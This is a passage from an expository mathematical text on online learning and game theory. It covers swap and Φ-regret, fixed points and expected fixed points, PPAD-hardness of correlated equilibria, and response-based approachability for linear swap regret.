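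Because of the exponent d, the new algorithm can need far more rounds than Blum and Mansour's when N is moderate. With a million actions and a target average swap regret of 0.2, the new bound requires more than 10²² rounds for every choice of d when exponential weights is the external rule, while Blum and Mansour's requires about 170 million. The new algorithm is better suited to problems where N is exponentially large or infinite. In a sequential game, for example, an action is a complete plan for every situation that may arise, so N grows exponentially with the size of the game tree. Von Stengel had listed finding a correlated equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time as an open problem. Dagan and colleagues solve the approximate version for any fixed ε.

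They also prove that the exponential dependence on accuracy is unavoidable. Up to logarithmic factors, any learner needs at least the smaller of N/ε² rounds and a number of rounds exponential in a power of 1/ε. This lower bound holds even if the opponent fixes all payoffs in advance and the learner may play mixed actions. If the learner must draw a single action in each round and its regret is measured on the drawn actions, it needs about N/ε² rounds at every level of accuracy.

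## Fixed points of general maps

To keep swap regret low, the learner plays a fixed point of the map p ↦ pQ, that is, a stationary distribution of Q. The same method works for other action sets and other ways of changing past play, as long as the learner can find fixed points of the corresponding maps. Finding a fixed point of a linear map means solving linear equations. Finding one for a nonlinear map can be extremely hard, but a learner who randomises does not need one.

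### Φ-regret

Take online linear optimisation on a compact convex set K in d-dimensional space, where the learner's payoff in round t is ⟨ℓ_t,x_t⟩. Let Φ be a family of maps from K to K. The *Φ-regret* after T rounds is the largest value, over all φ in Φ, of

⟨ℓ_1, φ(x_1) − x_1⟩ + … + ⟨ℓ_T, φ(x_T) − x_T⟩.

Φ-regret is how much more the learner would have earned by applying the best single map φ from a set Φ to every past choice. Greenwald and Jafari defined it for matrix games in 2003, and Stoltz and Lugosi extended it to convex sets in 2007. If Φ consists of the constant maps, Φ-regret is external regret. If the learner chooses mixed actions and Φ consists of the maps p ↦ pQ for all matrices Q of transition probabilities, it is swap regret.

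On a general convex set K there are more families of maps to consider. Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, study three families between the constant maps and all maps, including the linear maps and a family of maps that are linear on each piece of a subdivided K. A larger family gives a stronger guarantee, and they show that the five families, counting the constant maps and all maps, give different kinds of regret.

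### A learning rule that proposes maps

Their algorithm uses a rule for online linear optimisation whose choices are maps instead of points. Each round has three steps:

1. The rule picks a map φ_t from Φ.
2. The learner plays a fixed point of φ_t, that is, an x_t with φ_t(x_t) = x_t.
3. The learner sees ℓ_t and tells the rule that each map φ would have earned ⟨ℓ_t,φ(x_t)⟩.

The payoff in step 3 is linear in φ even if φ is a nonlinear function of x, because adding two maps adds their values at x_t. The rule needs Φ to be convex, so if Φ is a finite list of maps, the learner extends it to include all their weighted averages. This does not change the regret. A weighted average of continuous maps from K to K is also a continuous map from K to K, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

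Because x_t = φ_t(x_t), the learner's regret for any φ is

Σ_t ⟨ℓ_t, φ(x_t) − x_t⟩ = Σ_t ⟨ℓ_t, φ(x_t)⟩ − Σ_t ⟨ℓ_t, φ_t(x_t)⟩,

and the right-hand side is the rule's external regret for not having picked φ every time. The Φ-regret is therefore exactly the external regret of the rule. Approximate fixed points are good enough. If ℓ_t has length at most 1 and x_t is within 1/√t of φ_t(x_t), the errors add at most 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T ≤ 2√T.

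For example, let K = [0,1] and let Φ contain the weighted averages of two maps, one that moves x halfway to 0 and one that moves it halfway to 1. If the rule gives them weights 0.3 and 0.7, the proposed map is x ↦ x/2 + 0.35, and the learner plays its fixed point, 0.7.

In approachability terms, the vector payoff has one coordinate ⟨ℓ, φ_i(x) − x⟩ for each map φ_i. For a direction with weights α_i, the scalar payoff is ⟨ℓ, φ(x) − x⟩, where φ is the weighted average of the φ_i. If x is a fixed point of φ, this payoff is zero for every ℓ, so x is a forcing action. In regret matching, φ is a constant map, so its fixed point is its value.

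The running time depends on how the learner stores the maps. Let K be the cube [−1, 1]^d, and let Φ be the set of linear maps from K to K. Gordon and colleagues point out that Φ has (2d)^d corners. For d = 10 that is about ten trillion, too many for a rule that keeps a weight for each corner. But each map is then a matrix with only 100 entries, and a rule that works on the matrices directly takes time polynomial in d.

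### Which families allow low regret

The algorithm needs every φ in Φ to have a fixed point in K, but φ need not map all of K into K. For a convex and bounded set Φ of affine maps (a linear map plus a constant), Dann and colleagues prove that this fixed-point condition is sufficient, and also necessary if the payoff vectors can point in every direction.

Sufficiency follows from the algorithm above. For necessity, suppose some φ in Φ has no fixed point in K, and let V be the set of displacements φ(x) − x for x in K. Because φ is affine, V is compact and convex, and it does not contain the origin. Let w be the point of V nearest to the origin. By the projection inequality, ⟨w,v⟩ ≥ ‖w‖² > 0 for every v in V. If the opponent plays a fixed positive multiple of w in every round, the learner's regret for φ grows by at least a fixed positive amount per round, whatever the learner does.

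The map φ(x) = x + 1 on K = [0,1] has no fixed point, but whether its regret can grow depends on which payoff vectors the opponent can choose. The regret for φ is the sum of the numbers ℓ_t, so it equals T after T rounds if the opponent always chooses ℓ_t = 1, and it is never positive if the opponent can only choose ℓ_t ≤ 0.

The minimax argument that gave stationary distributions also shows that every affine map φ from K to itself has a fixed point. Here the learner chooses x and its loss is ⟨ℓ, φ(x) − x⟩. If it knows ℓ, it chooses an x that maximizes ⟨ℓ, x⟩. The argument needs the loss to be linear in x, which is true only because φ is affine. For other continuous maps we need Brouwer's theorem.

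### Maps that lead outside the action set

Dann and colleagues speak of *improper* Φ-regret when some maps lead outside K and the learner can still keep the regret low. Suppose there are three actions, and regret for action i counts with weight i. The corresponding maps are

φ_i(p) = p + i(e_i − p),

where e_i is the mixed action that always plays i. The map φ_3 sends e_1 to (−2, 0, 3), which is not a mixed action, but e_3 is a fixed point of φ_3. In this case the learner can avoid the outside points by multiplying all payoffs by 3 and dividing the weights by 3. The new maps move p a third of the way, two thirds of the way or all the way to e_i, so they stay inside K.

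Such a conversion is not always possible. Dann and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which each map adds to p its cross product with a fixed vector a. The cross product is zero exactly when p is a multiple of a, so each map has a fixed point if a has no negative entries. They prove that no linear change of payoffs and maps turns this problem into one whose maps stay inside K.

The lossless translation from approachability to improper Φ-regret works as follows. Take an approachability problem whose target is the set of vectors with no positive entry, and measure the loss by the largest coordinate of the total payoff. Write u(p,ℓ) for the weighted average of the coordinates with weights u. In the new problem the learner picks a pair (u′,p) and receives u′(p,ℓ). (To make this linear in the learner's choice, represent the pair by the table of all products of an entry of u′ and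 an entry of p.) For each u, let the map φ_u replace u′ by u′ + u. Its gain is

(u′ + u)(p,ℓ) − u′(p,ℓ) = u(p,ℓ).

Since u′ cancels, the Φ-regret is the maximum over u of the sum of u(p_t,ℓ_t) over t, which is the approachability loss. An algorithm for one problem therefore solves the other with the same guarantee. The maps send actions outside the action set because the weights u′ + u add up to 2. They have no fixed points, but this problem does not require them because its payoffs do not point in every direction. A forcing action p for u is enough, since moving from p to φ_u(p) then never gives a gain.

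The translation loses nothing, but it also makes nothing easier, because the learner still has to find the same forcing actions.

### From low regret back to a fixed point

The algorithm of Gordon and colleagues turns a method for finding fixed points into a rule with low Φ-regret. In *Computational Equivalence of Fixed Points and No Regret Algorithms*, Hazan and Kale (2007) proved the converse, that any rule with low Φ-regret can be used to find fixed points.

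Suppose we want a fixed point of φ, and φ belongs to Φ. Run the rule, and when it plays x_t, answer with the payoff vector ℓ_t = φ(x_t) − x_t. (If the rule minimises losses, the loss vector is x_t − φ(x_t).) The regret for φ is then

‖φ(x_1) − x_1‖² + … + ‖φ(x_T) − x_T‖².

If the rule guarantees that this sum is at most R_T, then in some round the distance between x_t and φ(x_t) is at most √(R_T/T). This bound tends to zero when the regret per round does, so for large T some x_t is nearly a fixed point of φ.

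Hazan and Kale divide each payoff vector by its length. The regret is then the sum of the distances rather than their squares, so some round has distance at most R_T/T. For a rule with regret √T, reaching a distance of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds under this bound and 100 million under the bound with squares. In both versions, the payoff vector depends on x_t, so the rule's guarantee must hold against an opponent who sees the learner's choice before responding.

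The rule must have low regret against φ itself, and in general low external regret would not do. An exception is a map that never increases distances. For such a map F with a fixed point x*, the inequality ‖F(x) − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² expands to

‖F(x) − x‖² ≤ 2⟨F(x) − x, x* − x⟩.

If the payoff vector is F(x) − x, the right-hand side is twice the regret added in this round for not having played x*. Any rule with low external regret therefore finds a fixed point of F. *A regret minimization approach to fixed-point iterations* (2025) uses a bound of this kind to turn such rules into fixed-point iterations. For example, online gradient ascent with step size 1/2 moves from x to the point halfway between x and F(x). For the earlier map F(x) = 1 − x on [0,1], where plain iteration fails, this step moves from 0 directly to the fixed point 1/2.

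### Why nonlinear maps are hard

Because of the converse, a fast rule with low Φ-regret cannot exist if finding fixed points of the maps in Φ is slow. The standard measure of this difficulty is a class of search problems called *PPAD*, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Its defining problem concerns a directed graph with exponentially many nodes, where each node has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out, so the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. A fast program computes the neighbours of any node. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist because a path in a finite graph has to stop somewhere, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains all problems that one can translate into this one.

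The problem of finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is in PPAD. To show this for a map on a triangle, we divide the triangle into many small ones and label each corner 1, 2 or 3 according to the direction in which the map moves it. We then walk from one small triangle to the next through sides labelled 1 and 2. A small triangle has at most two such sides, so the path never branches. One of these paths ends in a small triangle with all three labels, and the map moves its corners only slightly.

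Papadimitriou also showed that the Brouwer problem is PPAD-complete, meaning that every problem in PPAD translates into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Hazan and Kale point out that Nash equilibria are fixed points of a particular continuous map, so if Φ contains that map, finding a rule with low Φ-regret is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PPAD).

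Keeping the regret low can be hard even when the maps are simple. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is PPAD-hard, even at a modest level of accuracy, when K is the cube [0,1]^N and Φ consists of maps that come from polynomials of degree 2. Maps of degree 1 lead only to linear equations.

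### Expected fixed points

These hardness results assume that the learner plays a single point of K in each round. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the difficulty disappears if the learner may play a probability distribution μ over K and measures its regret on average over μ. An *expected fixed point* of φ is a distribution μ for which φ(x) and x have the same average for x drawn from μ, even if φ moves individual points.

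The earlier algorithm works with expected fixed points too. In round t, let μ_t be an expected fixed point of the proposed map φ_t, and let E denote the average over μ_t. The learner earns

E⟨ℓ_t,x⟩ = ⟨ℓ_t, E x⟩ = ⟨ℓ_t, E φ_t(x)⟩,

which is what the proposed map would have earned. The Φ-regret is again the external regret of the rule, and an error of ε in the expected fixed points adds at most ε to the average regret if ℓ_t has length at most 1.

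Expected fixed points are easy to compute. Start anywhere, apply φ repeatedly to get x_1, x_2 = φ(x_1), x_3 = φ(x_2) and so on, and let μ choose one of the first L points with equal probability. The average displacement is

(1/L) ((x_2 − x_1) + (x_3 − x_2) + … + (x_{L+1} − x_L)) = (x_{L+1} − x_1)/L.

Its length is at most the diameter of K divided by L. The map does not have to be continuous.

For example, let φ be the map on three actions that replaces action 1 by 2, 2 by 3 and 3 by 1, so that φ(p) = (p(3), p(1), p(2)). Starting from (1, 0, 0), the iterates cycle through the three actions and never converge. After three steps, μ gives each action probability 1/3, and the error is zero. After four steps, μ = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and φ(μ) = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), so the error vector is (−1/4, 1/4, 0). After 100 steps, it is (−0.01, 0.01, 0).

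In this example the average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is itself a fixed point. The average is a fixed point for every linear map, since φ(E x) = E φ(x) = E x, so a learner minimizing swap regret can average instead of solving a linear system. With 10,000 actions and an error of 0.05, averaging takes about 40 matrix-vector multiplications, or 4 billion products, while Gaussian elimination takes on the order of a trillion. Zhang and colleagues use this to get the fastest known algorithm, as of 2024, for correlated equilibria at moderate accuracy.

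For a nonlinear map, the mean of an expected fixed point need not be a fixed point. The map φ(x) = 1 − x² on [0,1] sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, so choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability is an expected fixed point. Its mean is 1/2, but φ(1/2) = 3/4, and the only fixed point of φ is about 0.618. A learner who plays 0 or 1 with equal probability has no regret for φ, because swapping the two points leaves the average payoff unchanged for any ℓ.

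The same example shows why Hazan and Kale's argument no longer yields a fixed point when the learner randomises. The payoff vector is then the average displacement E φ(x) − E x, which can be zero even though φ moves every point. Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker converse, that a rule with low Φ-regret over distributions yields expected fixed points.

Once the learner can avoid computing hard fixed points, it still needs a learning rule over Φ. Zhang and colleagues let the learner randomise over the corners of the cube, and let Φ contain the polynomials of degree k that send corners to corners. Each coordinate of such a map can be computed by a decision tree that reads at most 2k³ coordinates of the input x. The learner therefore reaches average regret ε within N^{O(k³)}/ε² rounds, which is polynomial in N and 1/ε for every fixed k, including k = 2.

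### High accuracy

Averaging needs on the order of 1/ε steps, so an error of 10⁻¹⁵ takes about 10¹⁵ applications of φ. Some methods for computing equilibria need errors this small. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides et al., 2025) gives an algorithm that finds an expected fixed point in time polynomial in the dimension d and in log(1/ε), so each additional digit of accuracy adds only moderate work.

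The algorithm runs the ellipsoid method on a problem that has no solution, as Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm for correlated equilibria does. The problem is to find a vector ℓ such that ⟨ℓ, φ(x) − x⟩ is at least ε for every x in K. No such ℓ exists, because ⟨ℓ, φ(x) − x⟩ is at most zero at the point x in K that maximises ⟨ℓ, x⟩. At each step, the method takes ℓ to be the centre of the current ellipsoid and uses this x to get a constraint that ℓ violates. By duality, some mixture of the points x found this way has an average displacement φ(x) − x of size at most about ε, and a convex program finds the weights.

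Consider the map on [0,1] with φ(0) = 1 and φ(x) = x/2 for all other x. It is discontinuous at 0 and has no fixed point. A positive ℓ leads to x = 1, where the displacement φ(x) − x is −1/2, and a negative ℓ leads to x = 0, where it is +1. Choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3 makes the average displacement zero.

The paper combines this with a rule for *k-dimensional* families, which contain all maps φ(x) = Am(x) + b from K to K, where m(x) is a fixed list of features and the matrix A and vector b have k entries in total. Polynomials of a fixed degree are an example. The learner reaches average Φ-regret ε after poly(k)/ε² rounds. A nearly matching lower bound shows that, for some k-dimensional families, any learner needs at least the smaller of √k/4 rounds and a number of rounds exponential in ε^(−1/6).

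### Swap regret without any map

The swap-regret algorithm of Dagan and colleagues and a similar one by Peng and Rubinstein, both from 2023, compute neither fixed points nor maps. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that these algorithms still produce expected fixed points in a certain sense, and the calculation behind the regret bound shows the connection.

The learner runs s copies of a rule for minimizing external regret at different speeds and, in each round, plays the choice of a copy picked at random. Copy 1 makes a new choice every round, copy 2 every M rounds, copy 3 every M² rounds and so on. Each copy restarts when the next slower copy changes its choice, so copy h completes a run of M steps while copy h + 1 keeps its choice x. If a run has average external regret at most ε, copy h's average payoff over that run is at least that of any fixed choice, including φ(x), minus ε.

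Let U_h be the average payoff of copy h, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Applying φ to the choices of copy h + 1 would have earned at most U_h + ε, and applying it to those of copy 1 at most 1. The average gain from φ over all copies is at most

(1/s) ((U_1 + ε − U_2) + … + (U_{s−1} + ε − U_s) + (1 − U_1)) ≤ ε + 1/s.

The terms cancel as they do for the iterates x, φ(x), φ(φ(x)), with copy h in place of the next iterate. But copy h does nearly as well as φ(x) for every map φ at once, so the learner never has to pick a map.

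Because this takes M^s rounds and s has to be about 1/ε, the regret shrinks only like 1/log T.

### Payoffs that are concave but not linear

Expected fixed points work because the payoff is linear in x. They are not enough in the many games where a player's payoff is only concave in its own strategy. For example, choosing 1 or −1 with equal probability is an expected fixed point of the map φ(x) = −x/2 on [−1,1], since x and φ(x) both average zero. But if the payoff is −x², the learner gets −1, while applying φ would have given −1/4.

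For concave payoffs, the distribution must satisfy E u(φ(x)) ≤ E u(x) for every concave function u, up to the allowed error. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, connect this condition to what they call a *fixed set*. This is a finite set S in which every point is a weighted average of the images φ(x) of points x in S. A fixed point is a fixed set with one element, and a cycle such as {0, 1} for the map 1 − x² is also a fixed set. The set {−1, 1} is not a fixed set of −x/2, because no weighted average of its images, 1/2 and −1/2, equals −1 or 1.

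Averaging iterates still gives an approximate fixed set with error ε from about 1/ε points. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that achieving much better accuracy is computationally hard in general. For sets of at most d^C points, there is a constant c such that finding a set with error d^(−c) is PPAD-hard.

The argument is easiest to follow for cycles. Suppose f changes distances by at most a factor Λ, and let f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x), which moves each point a fraction α of the way to f(x). If K has diameter 1 and x_1, …, x_k is a cycle of f_α, then all points of the cycle lie within kα of each other. The displacements f(x_i) − x_i therefore differ from one another by at most (Λ + 1)kα. They also add up to zero around the cycle, so each has length at most (Λ + 1)kα. For fixed k and small α, every point of the cycle is thus nearly a fixed point of f.

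A general fixed set is less rigid, because each point is an average of several images. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore combine copies of f with several values of α as separate blocks of coordinates of one large map. A fixed set of the large map must use the same averaging weights in every block. As α tends to zero, each point becomes an average of the other points alone, which forces connected points to merge. The average displacement under the stationary distribution of the weights is zero, so the points merge at a fixed point of f.

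To show hardness for games, consider an imitation game in which one player chooses x to match the other's point y, and the other chooses y to match f(x). In any correlated equilibrium, the points that a mediator recommends to the first player form a fixed set of f. Computing an approximate correlated equilibrium with a limited number of strategy combinations is therefore PPAD-hard in games with quadratic payoffs, even for two players. In matrix games, by contrast, a linear program finds an exact correlated equilibrium.

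### The complexity bounds as of late 2026

A *Φ-equilibrium* is a distribution over combinations of strategies in which no player gains, on average, by using a map in Φ to change its recommended strategy. If every player has low Φ-regret, average play is close to a Φ-equilibrium. The table follows *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) and covers games with a fixed number of players and d-dimensional strategy sets. "High accuracy" means time polynomial in log(1/ε).

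| Family Φ | Average regret ε against any opponent | Equilibrium, payoffs linear in own strategy | Equilibrium, concave payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear maps | polynomial in d and 1/ε | polynomial time, high accuracy | polynomial time, high accuracy |
| k-dimensional, k polynomial in d | polynomial in d and 1/ε | polynomial time, high accuracy | polynomial in 1/ε; high accuracy for quadratic payoffs |
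| All maps | exponentially many rounds in d when ε is 1/d^c for a suitable c | PPAD-hard for general polytopes; partly open for sequential games | PPAD-hard |

The exponential lower bound for all maps holds in sequential games, even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the opponent fixes its payoffs in advance. The algorithms of 2023 do not contradict it because they are polynomial only for constant ε. The bound rules out learning as an efficient way to compute accurate correlated equilibria in large games, but a method with access to the whole game might still be faster.

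For k-dimensional families and general concave payoffs, achieving high accuracy is at least as hard as finding fixed points of maps that shrink distances by a factor extremely close to 1. If f is such a map with fixed point x*, the function −‖x − x*‖ is concave, and testing a distribution against it forces the distribution to concentrate near x*. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding these fixed points in general, but one exists when distances are Euclidean, which is why quadratic payoffs are easier.

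The PPAD-hardness result for polytopes with linear payoffs again assumes a limit on the number of strategy combinations in the answer. The proof moves the quadratic term of the imitation game into the constraints on the players' strategies. It requires no further assumption when the error is exponentially small, but at error N^(−c), where N is the length of the game's description, it uses the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. This conjecture concerns circuits in which a constant fraction of the gates may fail, and OpenAI has announced a proof of it.

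*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) settles part of the open entry, for sequential games. The proof starts from an approximate Nash equilibrium, which can be found within PPAD. Players act independently in this equilibrium, so it may spread over exponentially many combinations of strategies. The proof keeps at most 1 + N(N − 1) of these combinations, where N is now the number of possible endings of the game, without changing any player's gain from any deviation. If the initial approximation is fine enough, there is an exact correlated equilibrium that uses only the remaining combinations, and a linear program finds it.

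Finding a correlated equilibrium of a sequential game is therefore no harder than finding a Brouwer fixed point. Cheval and colleagues also prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the number of combinations in the answer must stay within certain limits, which grow quadratically with the size of the game. Whether an algorithm without such a limit can run in polynomial time is still open.

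## Using a minimax solve in place of projections and fixed points

The strategies so far need either a projection onto the target set S or a fixed point of a map that a learning rule picks from a family Φ. Either step can take too much computation. *Response-Based Approachability with Applications to Generalized No-Regret Problems* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2015) gives a strategy that needs neither. In each round it solves one scalar game and finds one reply of the kind the response condition guarantees. A 2026 application of this strategy has the best known regret bound among efficient algorithms for linear swap regret on general convex sets.

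### When the projection is the hard part

Suppose that in each round a learner either works, for a reward of 1, or rests, for a reward of 0. The opponent sets the cost of working to 0 or 1, and the learner's average cost must not exceed 1/2. If the opponent sets the cost to 1 with probability q, the learner can work with probability p as long as pq ≤ 1/2, so the best expected reward is the smaller of 1 and 1/(2q).

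No strategy can guarantee this reward for the opponent's actual frequency of costly rounds. If work is costly throughout the first half of the game, the learner can work in only about half of those rounds. If work is free in the second half, the learner ends with an average reward of about 3/4, whereas the formula gives 1 for the overall frequency q = 1/2.

This becomes an approachability problem if the vector payoff lists the reward, the cost and q. The points that meet both goals do not form a convex set, so the learner aims for their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. Here, every point in the hull has a reward of at least 1 − q/2, which is 3/4 at q = 1/2.

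In this example we can find the hull by hand. But with many actions and several cost limits, the best reward is the value of a linear program that depends on q, and its hull usually has no simple formula, so projecting onto it is hard. Finding a reply to a given q still takes only one linear program. Bernstein and Shimkin mention a practical problem of this type, in which the learner combines several classifiers to detect as many true cases as possible while keeping the false alarm rate below a limit.

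The same thing happens whenever a problem specifies a good reply to each q and S is the convex hull of the resulting payoffs. S then satisfies the response condition by construction, even if nobody can describe its boundary. For example, when jobs are divided among machines to keep the largest load small, the reply gives each machine a share inversely proportional to its loss under q (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2013, *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, a preprint of the same work).

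### The strategy and its proof

The learner keeps a vector U, which starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Solve the scalar zero-sum game with payoff ⟨U,f(p,q)⟩, in which the learner minimises. The solution consists of an optimal action p_t for the learner and an optimal action q* for the opponent.
2. Play p_t and observe the vector payoff g_t.
3. Find a reply p* to q* with f(p*,q*) in S, and call r_t = f(p*,q*) the reference point.
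4. Add g_t − r_t to U.

The real opponent does not have to play q*, which is only used to produce a reference point. Earlier strategies based on replies needed calibrated forecasts of the opponent's real actions, and such forecasts are hard to compute.

To prove that the average payoff approaches S, let V be the value of the game in step 1. Because p_t is optimal, ⟨U,g_t⟩ ≤ V whatever the opponent does. Because q* is optimal, every action of the learner earns at least V against it, so ⟨U,r_t⟩ ≥ V. Therefore

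⟨U, g_t − r_t⟩ ≤ 0.

Each new vector thus has a non-positive inner product with the sum of the earlier ones, and such a sum grows slowly. If ρ is the largest distance between two payoffs, then

‖U + g_t − r_t‖² = ‖U‖² + 2⟨U, g_t − r_t⟩ + ‖g_t − r_t‖² ≤ ‖U‖² + ρ².

After T rounds, ‖U‖ is at most ρ√T. The average of the reference points lies in S because S is convex, and it differs from the average payoff by U/T. So d_T ≤ ρ/√T, the same rate as for Blackwell's strategy.

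The proof needs the minimax theorem in every round. The action p_t guarantees the learner the min-max value, while q* guarantees the opponent the max-min value, and the two inequalities combine only because these values are equal. Using this strategy to prove the minimax theorem would therefore be circular, whereas the proof through regret matching is not.

Bernstein and Shimkin also explain the strategy as Blackwell's strategy in a larger game. In this game, the learner picks a pair (p,q*), the opponent picks a pair (p*,q), and the payoff is f(p*,q*) − f(p,q). The target is the origin, so projecting onto it requires no computation. The origin is approachable because a learner who knew the opponent's pair could copy it and make the payoff zero.

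### The diagonal game again

In the diagonal game with U = (a,b), the scalar payoff is ap + bq. The learner plays 0 if a is positive and 1 if a is negative. The imagined action q* is 1 if b is positive and 0 if b is negative, and the reply to q* is p* = q*. The five rounds below use the same opponent actions as the earlier run. In round 1 every choice is optimal, so the learner opens with 0 and uses q* = 1/2.

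| Round | U before the round | Learner | Reference point | Opponent | Distance of the average from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0.707 |
| 2 | (−1/2, 1/2) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.354 |
| 3 | (−1/2, 1/2) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1/2, −1/2) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.177 |
| 5 | (1/2, −1/2) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The learner makes the same moves as with Blackwell's strategy. This holds after this opening whenever the opponent plays only 0 and 1, except that Blackwell's learner may play anything when the average is on the diagonal. From round 3 on, the response-based learner copies the opponent's move from two rounds earlier.

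In rounds 2, 3 and 5, U is perpendicular to the diagonal and the game has value 0, so both strategies use the diagonal as the separating line. They differ in round 4. The average before that round is (2/3, 2/3), which is in S, so Blackwell's strategy has no separating line. The other strategy still has one. Its U is (−1/2, −1/2) and the game has value −1/2, so the line is p + q = 1, which is perpendicular to the diagonal. This line separates the new payoff from the reference point (0, 0), but not from all of S.

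For the same U, the halfspace that contains S and touches it has the boundary p + q = 0, which passes through the origin. The minimax line is stricter here, and it is never less strict in general, because V is at most ⟨U,r_t⟩ and r_t is in S.

The learner pays for this by chasing a particular point of S. After round 5 the average payoff is (0.6, 0.6) and the average reference point is (0.5, 0.5). Both are on the diagonal, yet U is not zero. Bernstein and Shimkin describe two changes that avoid some of this effort:

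- If the learner can tell that the average payoff is in S, it may play anything, as long as it resets U to zero. Without the reset, the payoffs and reference points could drift apart while the learner idles.
- If S is unbounded in some direction, the learner should not correct errors in that direction. In the working example, a reward above the reference makes the first entry of U positive, and the unmodified strategy would push the reward down. Replacing such an entry by zero in step 1 solves the problem.

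### Linear swap regret

The strategy also helps when the difficulty comes from a family of maps. In online linear optimisation on a convex set K in d-dimensional space, with payoffs ⟨ℓ_t,x_t⟩ between −1 and 1, *linear swap regret* is Φ-regret for the family of all affine maps φ(x) = Mx + a from K to K. If K is the set of mixed actions, linear swap regret is ordinary swap regret.

In the fixed-point template, finding the fixed point of an affine map requires only solving a system of linear equations. Finding a map in Φ can be much harder, as Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024) show in *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games*. If K has a short list of corners, one can test whether an affine map sends K into itself by checking where it sends each corner. But if the learner can only query whether a given point is in K, this test can take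 a number of queries exponential in d.

Their proof compares the unit ball to a copy with a small cap removed. The map x ↦ −x sends the full ball to itself but sends some points of the cut ball into the missing cap. A query can distinguish the two sets only if it hits the cap, and there is room for exponentially many disjoint caps in d dimensions.

Daskalakis and colleagues avoid this obstacle with an algorithm that takes any affine map φ and finds the point x in K that φ moves least. If φ(x) = x, the learner has its fixed point. Otherwise, let u = φ(x) − x, and let y be the point of K farthest in direction u. Then φ pushes y farther in that direction and so out of K, which no map in Φ can do. This gives a linear inequality that every map in Φ satisfies and φ violates. The algorithm collects such inequalities into an outer approximation of Φ, which it refines with the ellipsoid method. Theirs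 was the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear swap regret on general convex sets, with a regret bound of order d⁴√T.

### Replacing the maps by a table

*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) avoids maps altogether. The regret for φ(x) = Mx + a is the sum of ⟨ℓ_t, Mx_t + a − x_t⟩. It depends on past play only through the totals of the products ℓ_t(i)x_t(j) and of the entries ℓ_t(i), which are the same for every φ. The vector payoff f(x,ℓ) therefore consists of the d² products ℓ(i)x(j) and the d entries ℓ(i).

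For each ℓ, let b(ℓ) be the point of K with the largest payoff ⟨ℓ,x⟩. The target S is the convex hull of the points f(b(ℓ),ℓ). No map in Φ gains anything at such a point, because φ(b(ℓ)) is also in K and cannot beat b(ℓ). The same is true of averages, so a map can gain only as much as the average payoff's distance from S allows:

linear swap regret ≤ 2T · d_T · F,

where F is the largest length of any φ in Φ, treating the entries of M and a as one long vector.

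The reply to ℓ is b(ℓ), and computing it only requires maximising a linear function over K. The vector U now consists of a d × d matrix A and a vector u of length d, and the scalar payoff is ⟨ℓ, Ax + u⟩. If the opponent may choose any ℓ that keeps payoffs between −1 and 1, the learner's minimax action is the x in K that minimises the size of Ax + u, measured in a norm that depends on K. When Ax + u = 0 has a solution in K, the minimax action is such a solution, and therefore a fixed point of the map x ↦ x + Ax + u.

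For K = [−1,1] and U = (−2, 1), the learner solves −2x + 1 = 0 and plays 1/2. For U = (−1, 2), the expression −x + 2 has no zero in K, so the learner plays 1, where it is smallest. The minimax problem always has a solution, whereas the fixed-point template needs a map with a fixed point in K, which is why it requires the search over Φ.

### Changing the coordinates first

Combining the two bounds gives linear swap regret of at most 4√T · B · F, where B is the largest length of any f(x,ℓ). B and F depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, if K is an ellipse with half-axes 100 and 1, the map (x,y) ↦ (−100y, x/100) sends K to itself and has length about 100. Shrinking the long axis by a factor of 100 turns K into a disc and the map into a quarter turn, which has length √2. Such changes of coordinates do not affect regret as long as we rescale ℓ to keep every payoff ⟨ℓ,x⟩ the same.

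Anagnostides and colleagues put K in *John's position*, meaning they choose coordinates in which the largest-volume ellipsoid inside K is the unit ball. If K is symmetric, so that it contains −x whenever it contains x, then in these coordinates it lies between the unit ball and a ball of radius √d. So x has length at most √d and ℓ has length at most 1, which gives B ≤ √(d + 1).

To bound F, they use a theorem that Fritz John proved in 1948. The ball touches the boundary of K at points ξ_i that have positive weights c_i with

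Σ c_i ξ_i = 0 and Σ c_i ⟨ξ_i,v⟩² = ‖v‖² for every vector v.

The weights add up to d, and K lies in every halfspace ⟨ξ_i,x⟩ ≤ 1. Since φ sends the unit ball into K, the largest value of ⟨ξ_i, Mx + a⟩ over the ball is at most 1. This value is ‖Mᵀξ_i‖ + ⟨ξ_i,a⟩, where Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged. Moving the second term to the right, squaring, and adding up with weights c_i gives

‖M‖² ≤ Σ c_i (1 − ⟨ξ_i,a⟩)² = d + ‖a‖²,

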